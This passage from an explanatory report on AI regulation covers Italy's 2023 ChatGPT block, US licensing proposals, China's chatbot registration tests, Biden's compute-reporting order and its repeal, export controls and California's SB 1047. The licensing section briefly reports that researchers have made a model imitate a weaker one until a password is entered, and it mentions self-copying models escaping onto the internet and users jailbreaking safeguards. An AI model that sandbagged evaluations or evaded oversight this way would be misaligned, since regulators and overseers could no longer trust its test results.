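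Economists have used the block to study how losing ChatGPT affects programmers' work. In a 2023 working paper, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while interest in tools for getting around the block rose. In a later paper with over 36,000 users, they found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. The two results are hard to reconcile, and neither is strong evidence that the block did lasting damage.

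### The fine and the Irish subsidiary

The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT returned. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine, as ABC News reported in *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The regulator found that OpenAI had not notified it of the March 2023 breach, had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis, and had failed to explain its use of data or check ages properly. According to the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), OpenAI had also mishandled the publicity campaign by arranging a newspaper interview and buying advertising space without first agreeing the content with the authority.

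The Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's civil court, annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 because the Garante was the wrong authority to impose it. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main European base leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the block, and in February 2024 the Irish authority recognised it as the company's base in the EU. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before February 2024. The court held that the Garante should have sent the whole case to Ireland, because it had not reached a final decision when OpenAI's base changed.

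The court did not decide OpenAI's other nine grounds of appeal, so it never ruled on whether the company had trained its models lawfully. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the ruling as overturning the substance of the decision, but the judgment doesn't support that. PPC Land concludes, more persuasively, that the rule gives companies a reason to establish themselves in one particular country. The annulment did not affect the 2023 block, and the court noted that national authorities can still take urgent provisional measures when the lead authority is in another country.

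### Why Italy could act in days

The Garante already had the power it needed under the GDPR, which had applied since 2018. Article 58 lets a data-protection authority restrict or ban a company's use of personal data. The GDPR also requires the company to show that it has a legal basis, which is close to what Malgieri and Pasquale wanted for high-risk AI. The Garante could see from OpenAI's website that there was no age check, and it did not have to prove that ChatGPT would hurt anyone in the future.

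Compliance was also easy to check, because anyone in Italy could try to open ChatGPT. OpenAI could end the block by publishing some documents and adding some forms, so it had little reason to fight. No authority had a comparable power to pause training, the evidence of danger was a forecast, and training took place inside private data centres, mostly in the United States.

American campaigners tried to use existing law. In the same week as the letter, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, whose president had signed it, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new releases of GPT models. The commission did not stop them. It can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, but it normally has to win an administrative case or persuade a court before it can halt a practice.

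## 2023: licences for frontier models

No American agency approved new AI models, and during 2023 a growing number of people asked Congress to create one that would. Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, was among the first. In April he told a Senate Armed Services subcommittee that the country needed "a licensing regime", in testimony that Anderljung and colleagues later quoted. He wanted the government to be able to stop companies from freely sharing models above a certain size and capability, and to require security guarantees before release.

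### Altman before the Senate

The idea reached a much larger audience on 16 May, when Sam Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, opened by playing a recorded imitation of his own voice. Software had cloned the voice from his Senate speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words.

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked the witnesses what they would do about AI. Altman said he would form an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. SecurityWeek reported that the proposed agency would block models that could copy themselves and escape onto the internet. Altman also wanted companies to test their models before release, with both outside testers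 and their own staff, and to publish the results. He was less definite about the legal form. SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted him suggesting a "combination of licensing or registration requirements", but a registration requirement alone would not let the government refuse permission.

The other witnesses disagreed with each other. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, also wanted a regulator and compared it to the Food and Drug Administration. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself, the Associated Press (2023) reported. The law firm Pillsbury counted the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and the Republican Lindsey Graham among the senators who supported an agency. Blumenthal told reporters that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs", according to Understanding AI's *Congress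 shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. Two years later Altman asked the Senate for regulation that "does not slow us down", Fortune (2025) reported.

### From testimony to a framework

Nine days after the hearing, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, published a blueprint for governing AI. It proposed licences for developers of highly capable models and for the data centres that train and run them. Cloud companies would have to know who their customers were, as banks do.

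*Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July, set out the case in detail. Its 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and think-tank researchers, though the paper notes that not all of them endorsed every claim. Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to develop safety standards, find out what developers were doing, and make developers comply, for example by requiring licences. They thought licensing could be excessive for the models then on sale, but warned that the next generation might have dangerous abilities and wanted governments to prepare by investing in standards and tests.

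Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, were less cautious. Their Bipartisan Framework for a US AI Act, published in September, called for an independent body to license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, which was already on the market. To get a licence, a developer would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants and would keep a public database of incidents. The framework was about a page long and left open what a model would have to do to pass.

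### One application, start to finish

*Certified Safe* describes an aviation-style procedure that covers much of what the framework omitted. A company training a model with 3×10^26 operations on 100,000 H100 chips would need about 87 days.

The company first reports its planned compute to the regulator, an imagined Federal AI Administration inside the Department of Energy. The plan exceeds 10^26 operations, the threshold above which the company needs a licence. The regulator could also call in a slightly smaller model, or one with an unusual design, for review.

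The company next applies for permission to train the model. A board of officials and independent experts examines the model's design, training data, timetable and release plan. The company must show that its data centres can resist theft and that its safety measures would cope with a model somewhat more capable than the one it expects. It must also forecast the model's performance at several checkpoints, which are saved versions from partway through training. The company has a reason to forecast honestly, because it will pay for unnecessary security if it overestimates the model's ability, and the board may interrupt the run if it underestimates it.

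If the board approves, training begins and inspectors compare each checkpoint with the forecast. The board can order a pause if, for example, the model already matches the best in the world on day 29, a third of the way through, and is still improving quickly.

Meanwhile the regulator writes the requirements for release, modelled on aviation rules, which can be extremely specific. One requires emergency lights to work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Aircraft with novel features must meet extra conditions, and the Airbus A380 had 32. Similarly, if tests during training show that an AI model will be able to use the internet by itself, the regulator could require it to obey the instructions that websites post for automated visitors.

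After training, the company runs an experiment for each requirement, using whatever techniques bring out the model's worst behaviour. The regulator has full access to the model and repeats a sample of the experiments, preferably without telling the company which ones. If the model fails, the company can alter it and repeat many of the tests, or ask for permission to release it more narrowly.

The certificate states where and how the company may deploy the model, and any other deployment is illegal. It may also require outside monitoring and an emergency shutdown procedure. The company and the regulator keep testing the model as people discover new ways to extend its abilities, and inspections continue. The regulator can fine the company, or suspend or revoke the certificate. The Federal Aviation Administration used a similar power in 2024 when it grounded Boeing's 737-9 MAX aircraft until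 they passed inspection.

### The case for asking first

Supporters of licensing argue that some mistakes with AI cannot be undone. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, which are the numbers that determine how it behaves. Within a week, people had posted the weights on several websites in breach of Meta's terms. LLaMA was not dangerous in the sense Anderljung and colleagues meant, but if it had been, a fine would not have retrieved the copies.

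Supporters also want a licence to train, because thieves can take a model before its release. A finished model is in effect one computer file, and anyone who steals it gains the result of training without paying for it. *Certified Safe* cites a RAND study which found that developers' security was inadequate and that even large investments might not keep out a determined state. This is a good argument for regulating data-centre security, but it doesn't by itself require a licence, because Congress could set a security standard and punish companies that fall short of it.

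Licensing also addresses the problem that developers know far more about their models than officials do. A company gains by keeping quiet if the regulator has to prove that its product is dangerous, but has to produce evidence if it needs permission. Companies can still cheat. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving, and regulators learned the truth when an employee defied his supervisors. An AI company could attempt something similar, since researchers have shown that a model can be made to imitate a weaker one until somebody enters a password.

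Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist and historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell have pointed out that a drug company has a strong reason not to cheat, because it earns most from its newest products and will need the regulator's approval again. AI developers are in a similar position because rivals overtake their models within a year or so.

### Altman's moat

Critics immediately suspected Altman's motives. *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI*, published by the free-market campaign group Americans for Prosperity in the week of the hearing, argued that OpenAI could easily afford a licence while a start-up might avoid growing large enough to need one. People on the left also worried about regulatory capture. Altman added to the suspicion on 24 May, eight days after he asked for a licensing agency, by warning that OpenAI might leave the EU because of over-regulation.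 Zhang opens his article with this episode.

A rule can benefit OpenAI and still be a good rule, so Altman's motives matter less than whom the rule would burden. A threshold of 10^26 operations would exempt almost every start-up. Anderljung and colleagues also suggested subsidies for smaller applicants and several defences against regulatory capture, including a waiting period before officials can work for companies they regulated. *Certified Safe* sorts the difficulties of licensing into "shallow", "deep" and "blurry", and classes the burden on small firms as shallow.

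That verdict depends on the threshold staying high. The best model of 2021, DeepMind's Gopher, had 280 billion parameters, and by late 2023 a model with 7 billion outperformed it. If smaller models gain a dangerous ability in the same way, the regulator must either lower the threshold, which extends licensing to smaller companies, or let dangerous models go unlicensed. *Certified Safe* describes this problem as deep.

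In June 2023, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued against licensing largely because the cost of training would keep falling, making a licensing regime harder and harder to enforce. They also thought that licensing would concentrate the industry in a few companies, and that a flaw in one company's model would then appear in every product built on it. They proposed instead to assume that bad actors will get the technology and to strengthen the defences of whatever they might attack.

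Both sides are partly right, because the cost of matching last year's best model falls quickly while the cost of building this year's best model has been rising. Anderljung and colleagues observed that other developers commonly reproduce a new result within one or two years. A licence that covers only frontier models would therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability by about that long, which is useful if defenders can use the time.

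### No clinical trial for a chatbot

Drug regulators can rely on statistics because the patients in a trial resemble the people who will take the drug later. If 3,000 patients take a medicine and none suffers liver failure, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000 (with 95% confidence). Testing a chatbot with 3,000 questions doesn't give the same assurance, because some users will deliberately search for a question that gets past the safeguards and share it when they find it.

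*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) found several problems with the comparison between AI and drugs. Regulators can say exactly what a pill is, but an AI product is harder to define because several companies may contribute to it and later changes alter what it can do. The harms are also more uncertain, because nobody knows the odds or has a full list of what could go wrong. *Certified Safe* quotes the view that approval belongs to a "world of large samples and well-defined risks".

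Supporters of licensing admire an American rule for commercial space launches, which requires a calculation before launch showing that certain hazards will cause no more than 0.0001 expected casualties, or one for every 10,000 launches. Nobody could do that calculation for a frontier model. *Certified Safe* rates both its list of requirements and the experiments meant to prove them as deep problems.

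One reply is that a regulator could ask for a structured argument instead of a single number, as happens in some safety-critical industries. The company would break the claim that its model is safe into smaller claims and give evidence for each. The other reply is that Congress first required FDA approval for new drugs in 1938 but did not require clinical trials of safety and effectiveness until 1962.

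The history of drug regulation gives supporters of licensing only limited encouragement, because regulators in 1938 could test drugs for poison. An AI regulator set up in 2023 would have had no comparable test for whether a model might escape human control, so its first decisions would have rested largely on judgement. This is the most serious objection, and the people who have worked hardest on a licensing scheme largely accept it.

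### Who would read the application

Licensing requires expert judgement, and most of the experts work for AI companies. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023), Neel Guha and colleagues at Stanford examined whether licensing, disclosure, registration and auditing were technically and institutionally feasible. They noted that a licensing authority needs criteria for granting and revoking licences, often before it has any experience to base them on. A poorly staffed agency would probably borrow those criteria from the applicants. Anderljung and colleagues also warned that a lack of expertise makes regulatory capture more likely.

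A frontier AI regulator might receive applications for a few dozen models a year. It would need far less money than the FDA, although it would have to compete with AI companies' salaries. The FDA oversees around 30,000 products and 40,000 facilities, and its 2024 budget was $7.2 billion, of which $4.6 billion was for the safety of medical products.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to begin regulating before regulators have enough expertise. The law would at first set broad principles, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure. Developers would work out how to comply, regulators and outside auditors would watch them closely, and officials would add more specific rules as they learned. The proposal assumes that regulators can judge a company's safety practices better than they can design them, which seems right. But it somewhat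 weakens the defences against regulatory capture, because a broad principle gives an official more room to refuse an application for a bad reason, or to approve one because the company is persuasive.

### Models that anyone can download

Licensing threatens open-weight developers more directly than it threatens small ones. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot monitor the users, remove a dangerous feature or obey an order to recall the model. A licence with conditions like those in *Certified Safe* could allow an open release only if the model stayed safe after other people removed its safeguards, which might amount to a ban on open releases of highly capable models.

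Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, objected to licensing in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a reply to *Frontier AI Regulation*. He compared models to computers and pens, whose makers cannot guarantee what people will do with them. He argued that a developer who had to prove a general-purpose model safe in every possible use could never publish one. A few companies and governments would keep the full models, and everyone else would get restricted versions. Howard feared that concentration of power more than misuse, and he wanted governments to regulate harmful uses.

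Anderljung and colleagues had called open release an important public good. They suggested that developers might hold back a dangerous model for a while, as security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the manufacturer has fixed it. But the manufacturer can usually do that within months, and everyone can tell when it has. Nobody could say what would count as a fix for a model that helps people make weapons, so the delay could easily become permanent.

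The strength of Howard's argument depends on how dangerous the best models become. He is right that openness is worth the risk if they only make existing crimes slightly easier. But if one of them let an amateur start a pandemic, a law against that use would offer little protection. In 2023 the evidence supported Howard's view of existing models, but nobody had good evidence about the next ones.

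### Permission to speak

Like the licences that Malgieri and Pasquale proposed, a licence for frontier models raises a problem under American free-speech law, because it could be a prior restraint, a rule that requires official permission before publication. Americans for Prosperity called AI licences "a backhanded attempt to license speech" and asked whether the conservative search engine TUSK would get one for its chatbot. Officials who disliked the chatbot's answers could refuse the licence and give a technical reason.

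The nearest precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export encryption software and treated publication on the internet as export. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish a program he had written, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint on his source code. The court withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the case is a warning to legislators but sets no binding rule.

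Supporters of licensing can reply that weights differ from source code, because programmers read source code to learn from each other and no one can read billions of weights. They can add that a licence to train a model controls what a company does with its machines, which is further from speech than publication is. These replies are reasonable for a narrow licence that covers theft and weapons, but weaker for *Certified Safe*, which would include bias and misinformation among the requirements for release. If an official can refuse a model because of the opinions or false statements it produces, the licence depends on content, and the constitutional objection is much harder to answer.

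### China's registration system

China has no such constitutional obstacle, and it began requiring approval for public chatbots while Americans were still debating. Seven government bodies issued its Interim Measures for generative AI services on 10 July 2023, effective 15 August. Zhang explains that services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability.

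Before offering the public a service that can influence opinion, a company must assess the service's security and file the results with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The local branch reviews the file and passes it to the national office. A technical standard of February 2024 describes the tests. The company writes at least 2,000 questions covering the forbidden kinds of content, and at least 90% of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. It must also answer nearly all of a separate set of harmless questions, so a company cannot pass by making a chatbot that refuses everything.

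This is formally a filing, and the older rules on algorithms give officials 30 working days to process a complete one, but companies wait for approval before they launch, often for months. Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until 31 August, when the first group of companies received approval. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025.

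These numbers are evidence against the claim that any licence will stifle an AI industry. But the Chinese system licenses public services, which is not what Altman or Matheny had in mind. A company can train a model of any size and use it internally without registering it. The system also doesn't depend on solving the testing problem, because Chinese officials know which answers they want. A test for forbidden opinions is much easier to write than a test for whether a model will help to build a weapon or evade control. China has shown that prior approval is practical for censorship, the use that American opponents of licensing feared.

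### Why Congress never voted

No bill to license frontier models reached the floor of either chamber of Congress in 2023, so Congress never voted the idea down. The best-known proposal, the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, was an outline with no legal text. On the day of Altman's testimony, Fortune (2023) reported "no immediate sign" that Congress would write sweeping rules.

The explanation is partly procedural. In June the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, launched his own AI framework. He spent the autumn holding closed forums with executives, researchers and campaigners before asking committees to legislate. The House of Representatives had no Speaker for three weeks in October and could pass almost nothing.

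The supporters also disagreed on what they wanted. Altman spoke of licensing or registration, Microsoft wanted to license data centres as well as models, and IBM opposed licensing the technology at all. Understanding AI said Altman's proposal was not "ready for prime time". Sceptics could also argue that a new agency was unnecessary, because in April four federal bodies, including the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice, had announced that they would enforce existing laws against AI companies.

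AI had caused no disaster like the drug poisonings of 1937, and the harms that licensing was meant to prevent were still forecasts. At the end of October, President Biden issued an executive order that required developers to report their largest training runs. The order did not need a vote in Congress.

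## 2023 to 2025: reporting rules for computing power, and their repeal

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order covered many subjects, including discrimination and consumer fraud. It let companies train any model, but required developers of the largest ones to report their work to the Commerce Department. Whether a developer had to report depended on how much computing power it used for training.

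### The case for watching chips

Four months later, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Girish Sastry and co-authors, 2024) made the fullest argument for this approach. Developers need data, algorithms and chips to build a model, and the paper argued that governments can control chips most easily.

Large training runs are detectable because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. A data centre with 100,000 H100s draws roughly 150 megawatts, enough to power more than 100,000 American homes. Officials can count chips, and sellers can refuse to supply them, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. Very few firms make the chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

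A government can use these properties to find out who is building powerful AI, or to influence who can build it. Biden's order mainly did the first. But counting chips doesn't show what they are being used for. Sastry and his co-authors also warned that badly designed controls could damage privacy and concentrate power.

### What developers had to report

*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), the text of Biden's order, set the main reporting threshold at 10^26 training operations, about five times the estimated compute used to train GPT-4. A company training or planning to train a model above that threshold had to describe the work and its security measures, say who held the model's weights, and report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The order named biological weapons, software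 vulnerabilities and models that copy themselves.

For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations. These models are usually much smaller than chatbots, and some people fear that they could help to design a pathogen. A hundred H100s could perform 10^23 operations in about a month, so this part of the order could apply to university laboratories as well as large technology companies.

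Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and capacity, whatever it was used for. The order defined a large cluster as one with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. At 40% of that speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in 29 days.

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence and demand information from companies. The Commerce Department used that power on 26 January 2024 to send a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing large models. The government therefore collected some reports before writing a permanent reporting rule.

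### Cloud companies and their foreign customers

A foreign developer could avoid those reports by renting American chips. Three days after the survey, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, published *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (BIS, 2024), a proposed know-your-customer rule for cloud companies. An American provider would have to verify each foreign customer's identity. It would also have to tell the department when it knew that a foreign customer could use its service to train a large model capable of assisting cyberattacks. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to check their customers too.

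The idea of identity checks came from Donald Trump. On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, he ordered the department to propose them because he was worried about hackers who rented American servers, used them for an attack and quickly moved to others. Biden's order added the reports on AI training.

When BIS asked for views in 2021, most respondents were concerned about the cost. Some thought that skilled criminals would evade identity checks. BIS also wanted the power to restrict accounts from particular countries or people, and some respondents warned that this would drive foreign customers to non-American providers. Others wanted the rule to cover as many services as possible. The law firm Morrison Foerster pointed out in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that the definition of a model that could assist cyberattacks might include every sufficiently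 large model.

The objection about evasion is much stronger for hackers than for AI developers. A hacker can rent one server for an afternoon with a false name and a stolen card. A developer needs thousands of chips for weeks and may owe the provider tens of millions of dollars, so the provider would normally want to know who was paying. A developer could still hide behind a shell company or split the work between providers, so the rule would have needed checks on ownership and some way to compare providers' records. BIS had not issued a final version of the rule when Biden left office.

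### A report every quarter

In September 2024 BIS proposed to replace the one-off survey with regular reports. Under *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024), a developer or cluster owner above the thresholds would email BIS every quarter about its plans for the next six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing to report. BIS planned a separate survey for biological models.

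BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. For 15 companies, that would be about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one employee's time. This is a trivial burden for a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations. BIS also promised to keep the answers confidential, though a collection of every leading developer's plans and security arrangements would have been an attractive target for spies.

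The legal objection was more serious. Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War to keep the armed forces supplied, and critics said Biden was stretching it into a law for regulating AI. BIS replied that weapons makers already used AI, so the government needed to know whether American companies could supply reliable and secure models, and to prepare for enemies using such models.

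The Act allows the government to demand information for studies of the defence industry, and BIS had long conducted surveys under it. Asking companies about their chips and security fits that purpose fairly well. A permanent duty to report whether a chatbot might copy itself fits it less well, although BIS could argue that the army shouldn't buy such a chatbot. No court settled whether the Act allowed such a duty.

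Opponents also feared that reporting was a first step towards licensing. Neither the order nor the proposed rule let BIS refuse permission for a training run. But a licensing authority would need much the same information, and the procedure in *Certified Safe* begins with a developer reporting its planned compute. Some supporters wanted the government to go further. The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024) asked for wider reporting, a confidential channel for employees to pass on information, and a registry of chips. But the reports could also have weakened the case for licensing, if they had shown that the models were safe.

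The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

### Trump revokes the order

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Republican Party's 2024 platform had promised to do so, on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on AI. Three days later he signed an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, and told officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order. The White House said Biden's requirements were unnecessarily burdensome and would stifle private innovation.

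That complaint doesn't fit the reporting duty well, because the duty covered few companies and took little time. It makes more sense as an objection to the whole order, which also instructed dozens of agencies to write guidance on AI, or to the further rules opponents expected. The revocation removed the presidential instruction behind the proposed quarterly reports but left the Defense Production Act unchanged, so a later president could try to require such reports again.

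### The Diffusion Rule

In his last week in office Biden had introduced a much stronger measure, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It took effect on 13 January 2025, though companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. Exporters would need a licence from BIS, or an exemption, to send advanced AI chips almost anywhere in the world. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes it as a global licensing regime. American companies could still train models at home without a licence.

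The rule limited countries' access to chips according to how much the US government trusted them. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, it exempted 18 allies, including Britain, France and Japan, and capped imports for about 120 countries. The basic cap was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s per country over three years, though approved companies could get more. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could not buy the chips. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not of open-weight models.

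BIS (2025) said the controls were necessary for national security. The US already restricted chip sales to China, but Chinese companies could buy smuggled chips or rent computing power in countries where that restriction did not apply. Caps and licences would let BIS demand better security from foreign data centres before they received large numbers of chips.

Nvidia opposed the rule from the start, as Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported. Many of the countries facing caps also opposed it. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were exempt, so Poland, a NATO member, faced limits that Germany did not. The European Commission objected that the EU was a single market and posed no threat to American security.

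Opponents also argued that countries unable to get enough American chips would buy Chinese ones. How much that mattered depended on how many sufficiently good chips China could spare for export. If it could spare few, the caps would have slowed AI in those countries without helping China much, but if it could spare many, American companies would have lost customers and the US government would have lost its influence over how foreign data centres used their chips.

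On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Commerce Department announced it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. Associated Press' *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets* (2025) attributed the decision to complaints from the technology industry and other countries. The department said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier partners. The complaint about allies was sound, but it supported changing the list of countries as much as abandoning the rule.

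### Repeal by press release

The department had only issued a press release, although newspapers reported that the rule was gone. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to examine the announcement. A year after the press release, GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) found that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in force. It also concluded that a blanket promise not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

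The law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted that a later administration could in theory pursue sales that relied on the press release, because the government has five years to bring a case for violating export controls. In February 2026, BIS sent the White House a rule to review that would have rescinded parts of the framework, but it withdrew the rule in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

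BIS finally repealed the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 and used the same document to impose new controls. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates now need a licence, with some exceptions. The limits on exporting model weights no longer apply.

The new rule also revives a version of the know-your-customer proposal. An exporter needs a licence to supply chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will rent a Chinese-owned company more computing power than a set limit, equivalent to only about 760 H100s. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that BIS expects exporters to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and their owners. The 2024 proposal would have covered all foreign customers of American cloud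 companies, whereas this rule applies to Chinese customers of data centres abroad.

The rule also left Trump's officials open to the legal complaint that critics had made against Biden, that he was using an old statute for a purpose Congress never intended. BIS had previously advised that selling computing power was not an export, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought the existing law was insufficient. Congress had not passed the bill when BIS issued the rule. Trump's officials now accepted licences and customer checks to keep computing power from China, but still rejected reports on the safety of American models.

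### How a fixed threshold decays

Even if Trump had kept Biden's order, its threshold of 10^26 operations would have become less useful every year, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less compute. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a result that once needed 10^26 operations needs 10^26 ÷ 3^4, or about 1.2×10^24, after four years. If it improves sixfold a year, the same result needs about 8×10^22, which is below even the order's threshold for biological models.

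| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Operations needed after four years | H100s needed to finish in 29 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 100,000 |
| 1.8-fold | 9.5×10^24 | 9,500 |
| Threefold | 1.2×10^24 | 1,200 |
| Sixfold | 8×10^22 | 80 |

Inspectors can find a data centre with 100,000 chips from its electricity use, but 80 chips fit in ten ordinary AI servers. As efficiency improves, developing a particular ability takes fewer chips, so it becomes harder to detect as well as cheaper.

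Nobody knows precisely how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance is falling. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that it halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. Their range was five to 14 months, or a 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold reduction each year. A 2025 Epoch study, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a different method and produced somewhat higher estimates of the rate.

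Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that most of the improvement since 2012 came from changes that help large models much more than small ones. If that is right, developers with few chips gain less than the average suggests, and the lower rows of the table overstate what they can do.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, gives a rough check. By the rule of thumb for training compute, its 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens imply about 3.3×10^24 operations, a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. It outperformed GPT-4, which was released 21 months earlier, on many tests. This implies that training efficiency improved about 2.8-fold a year. The comparison is only one data point and relies on an uncertain figure for GPT-4, but it makes a rate of around threefold a year plausible.

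Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more compute when it runs. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, works through a problem at length before answering. BIS's proposed rule defined training to include reinforcement learning, which teaches models to reason this way, but not the compute used on each answer. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2023 that, for some tasks, using ten to 100 times more compute on each answer could replace a tenfold increase in training compute. On those tasks, the 1.2×10^24 operations in the table would fall to about 1.2×10^23.

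Someone who needs only one good answer can afford this trade, even though it is expensive for a company that answers millions of questions a day. A person seeking help with a weapon might therefore get more from a small model than you would expect from its training compute.

Grok 3, which Musk's xAI released in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order, was probably among the first models above the 10^26 threshold. Biden had anticipated that models would outgrow the thresholds and had told the Commerce Department to update them regularly. But officials would have had to decide which models they wanted to monitor. They would have had to raise the threshold to keep monitoring only the few most advanced models, or lower it, as a licensing authority would, to keep monitoring every model with a known dangerous ability.

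When a reporting rule becomes outdated, the damage is limited to some missed models or useless paperwork, but an outdated ban permits the training it was meant to prevent. A treaty that prohibits large training runs therefore needs a limit that falls over time, like Yudkowsky's, and inspectors must find smaller groups of chips each time it falls.

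## 2024: California's SB 1047, permit bills and India's withdrawn permission rule

Biden's order only required developers to report what they were doing. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a California bill that would also make them take precautions. It became one of the most bitterly disputed AI bills in the United States, although it demanded less than several proposals that few people noticed.

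### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered AI models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It also covered new models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would update the operation thresholds every year, but the dollar thresholds could rise only with inflation.

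The $100 million test was meant to protect small firms, but it would have weakened the bill over time. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost $70 million, so $100 million buys about 1.4×10^26. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, the same money will buy about 5.7×10^26 after five years. The bill would therefore have exempted larger and larger training runs, and the agency could not have covered them by lowering the operation threshold.

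Wiener wanted to prevent what the bill called "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included casualties or damage on the same scale caused by a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of similar severity counted too, but the bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

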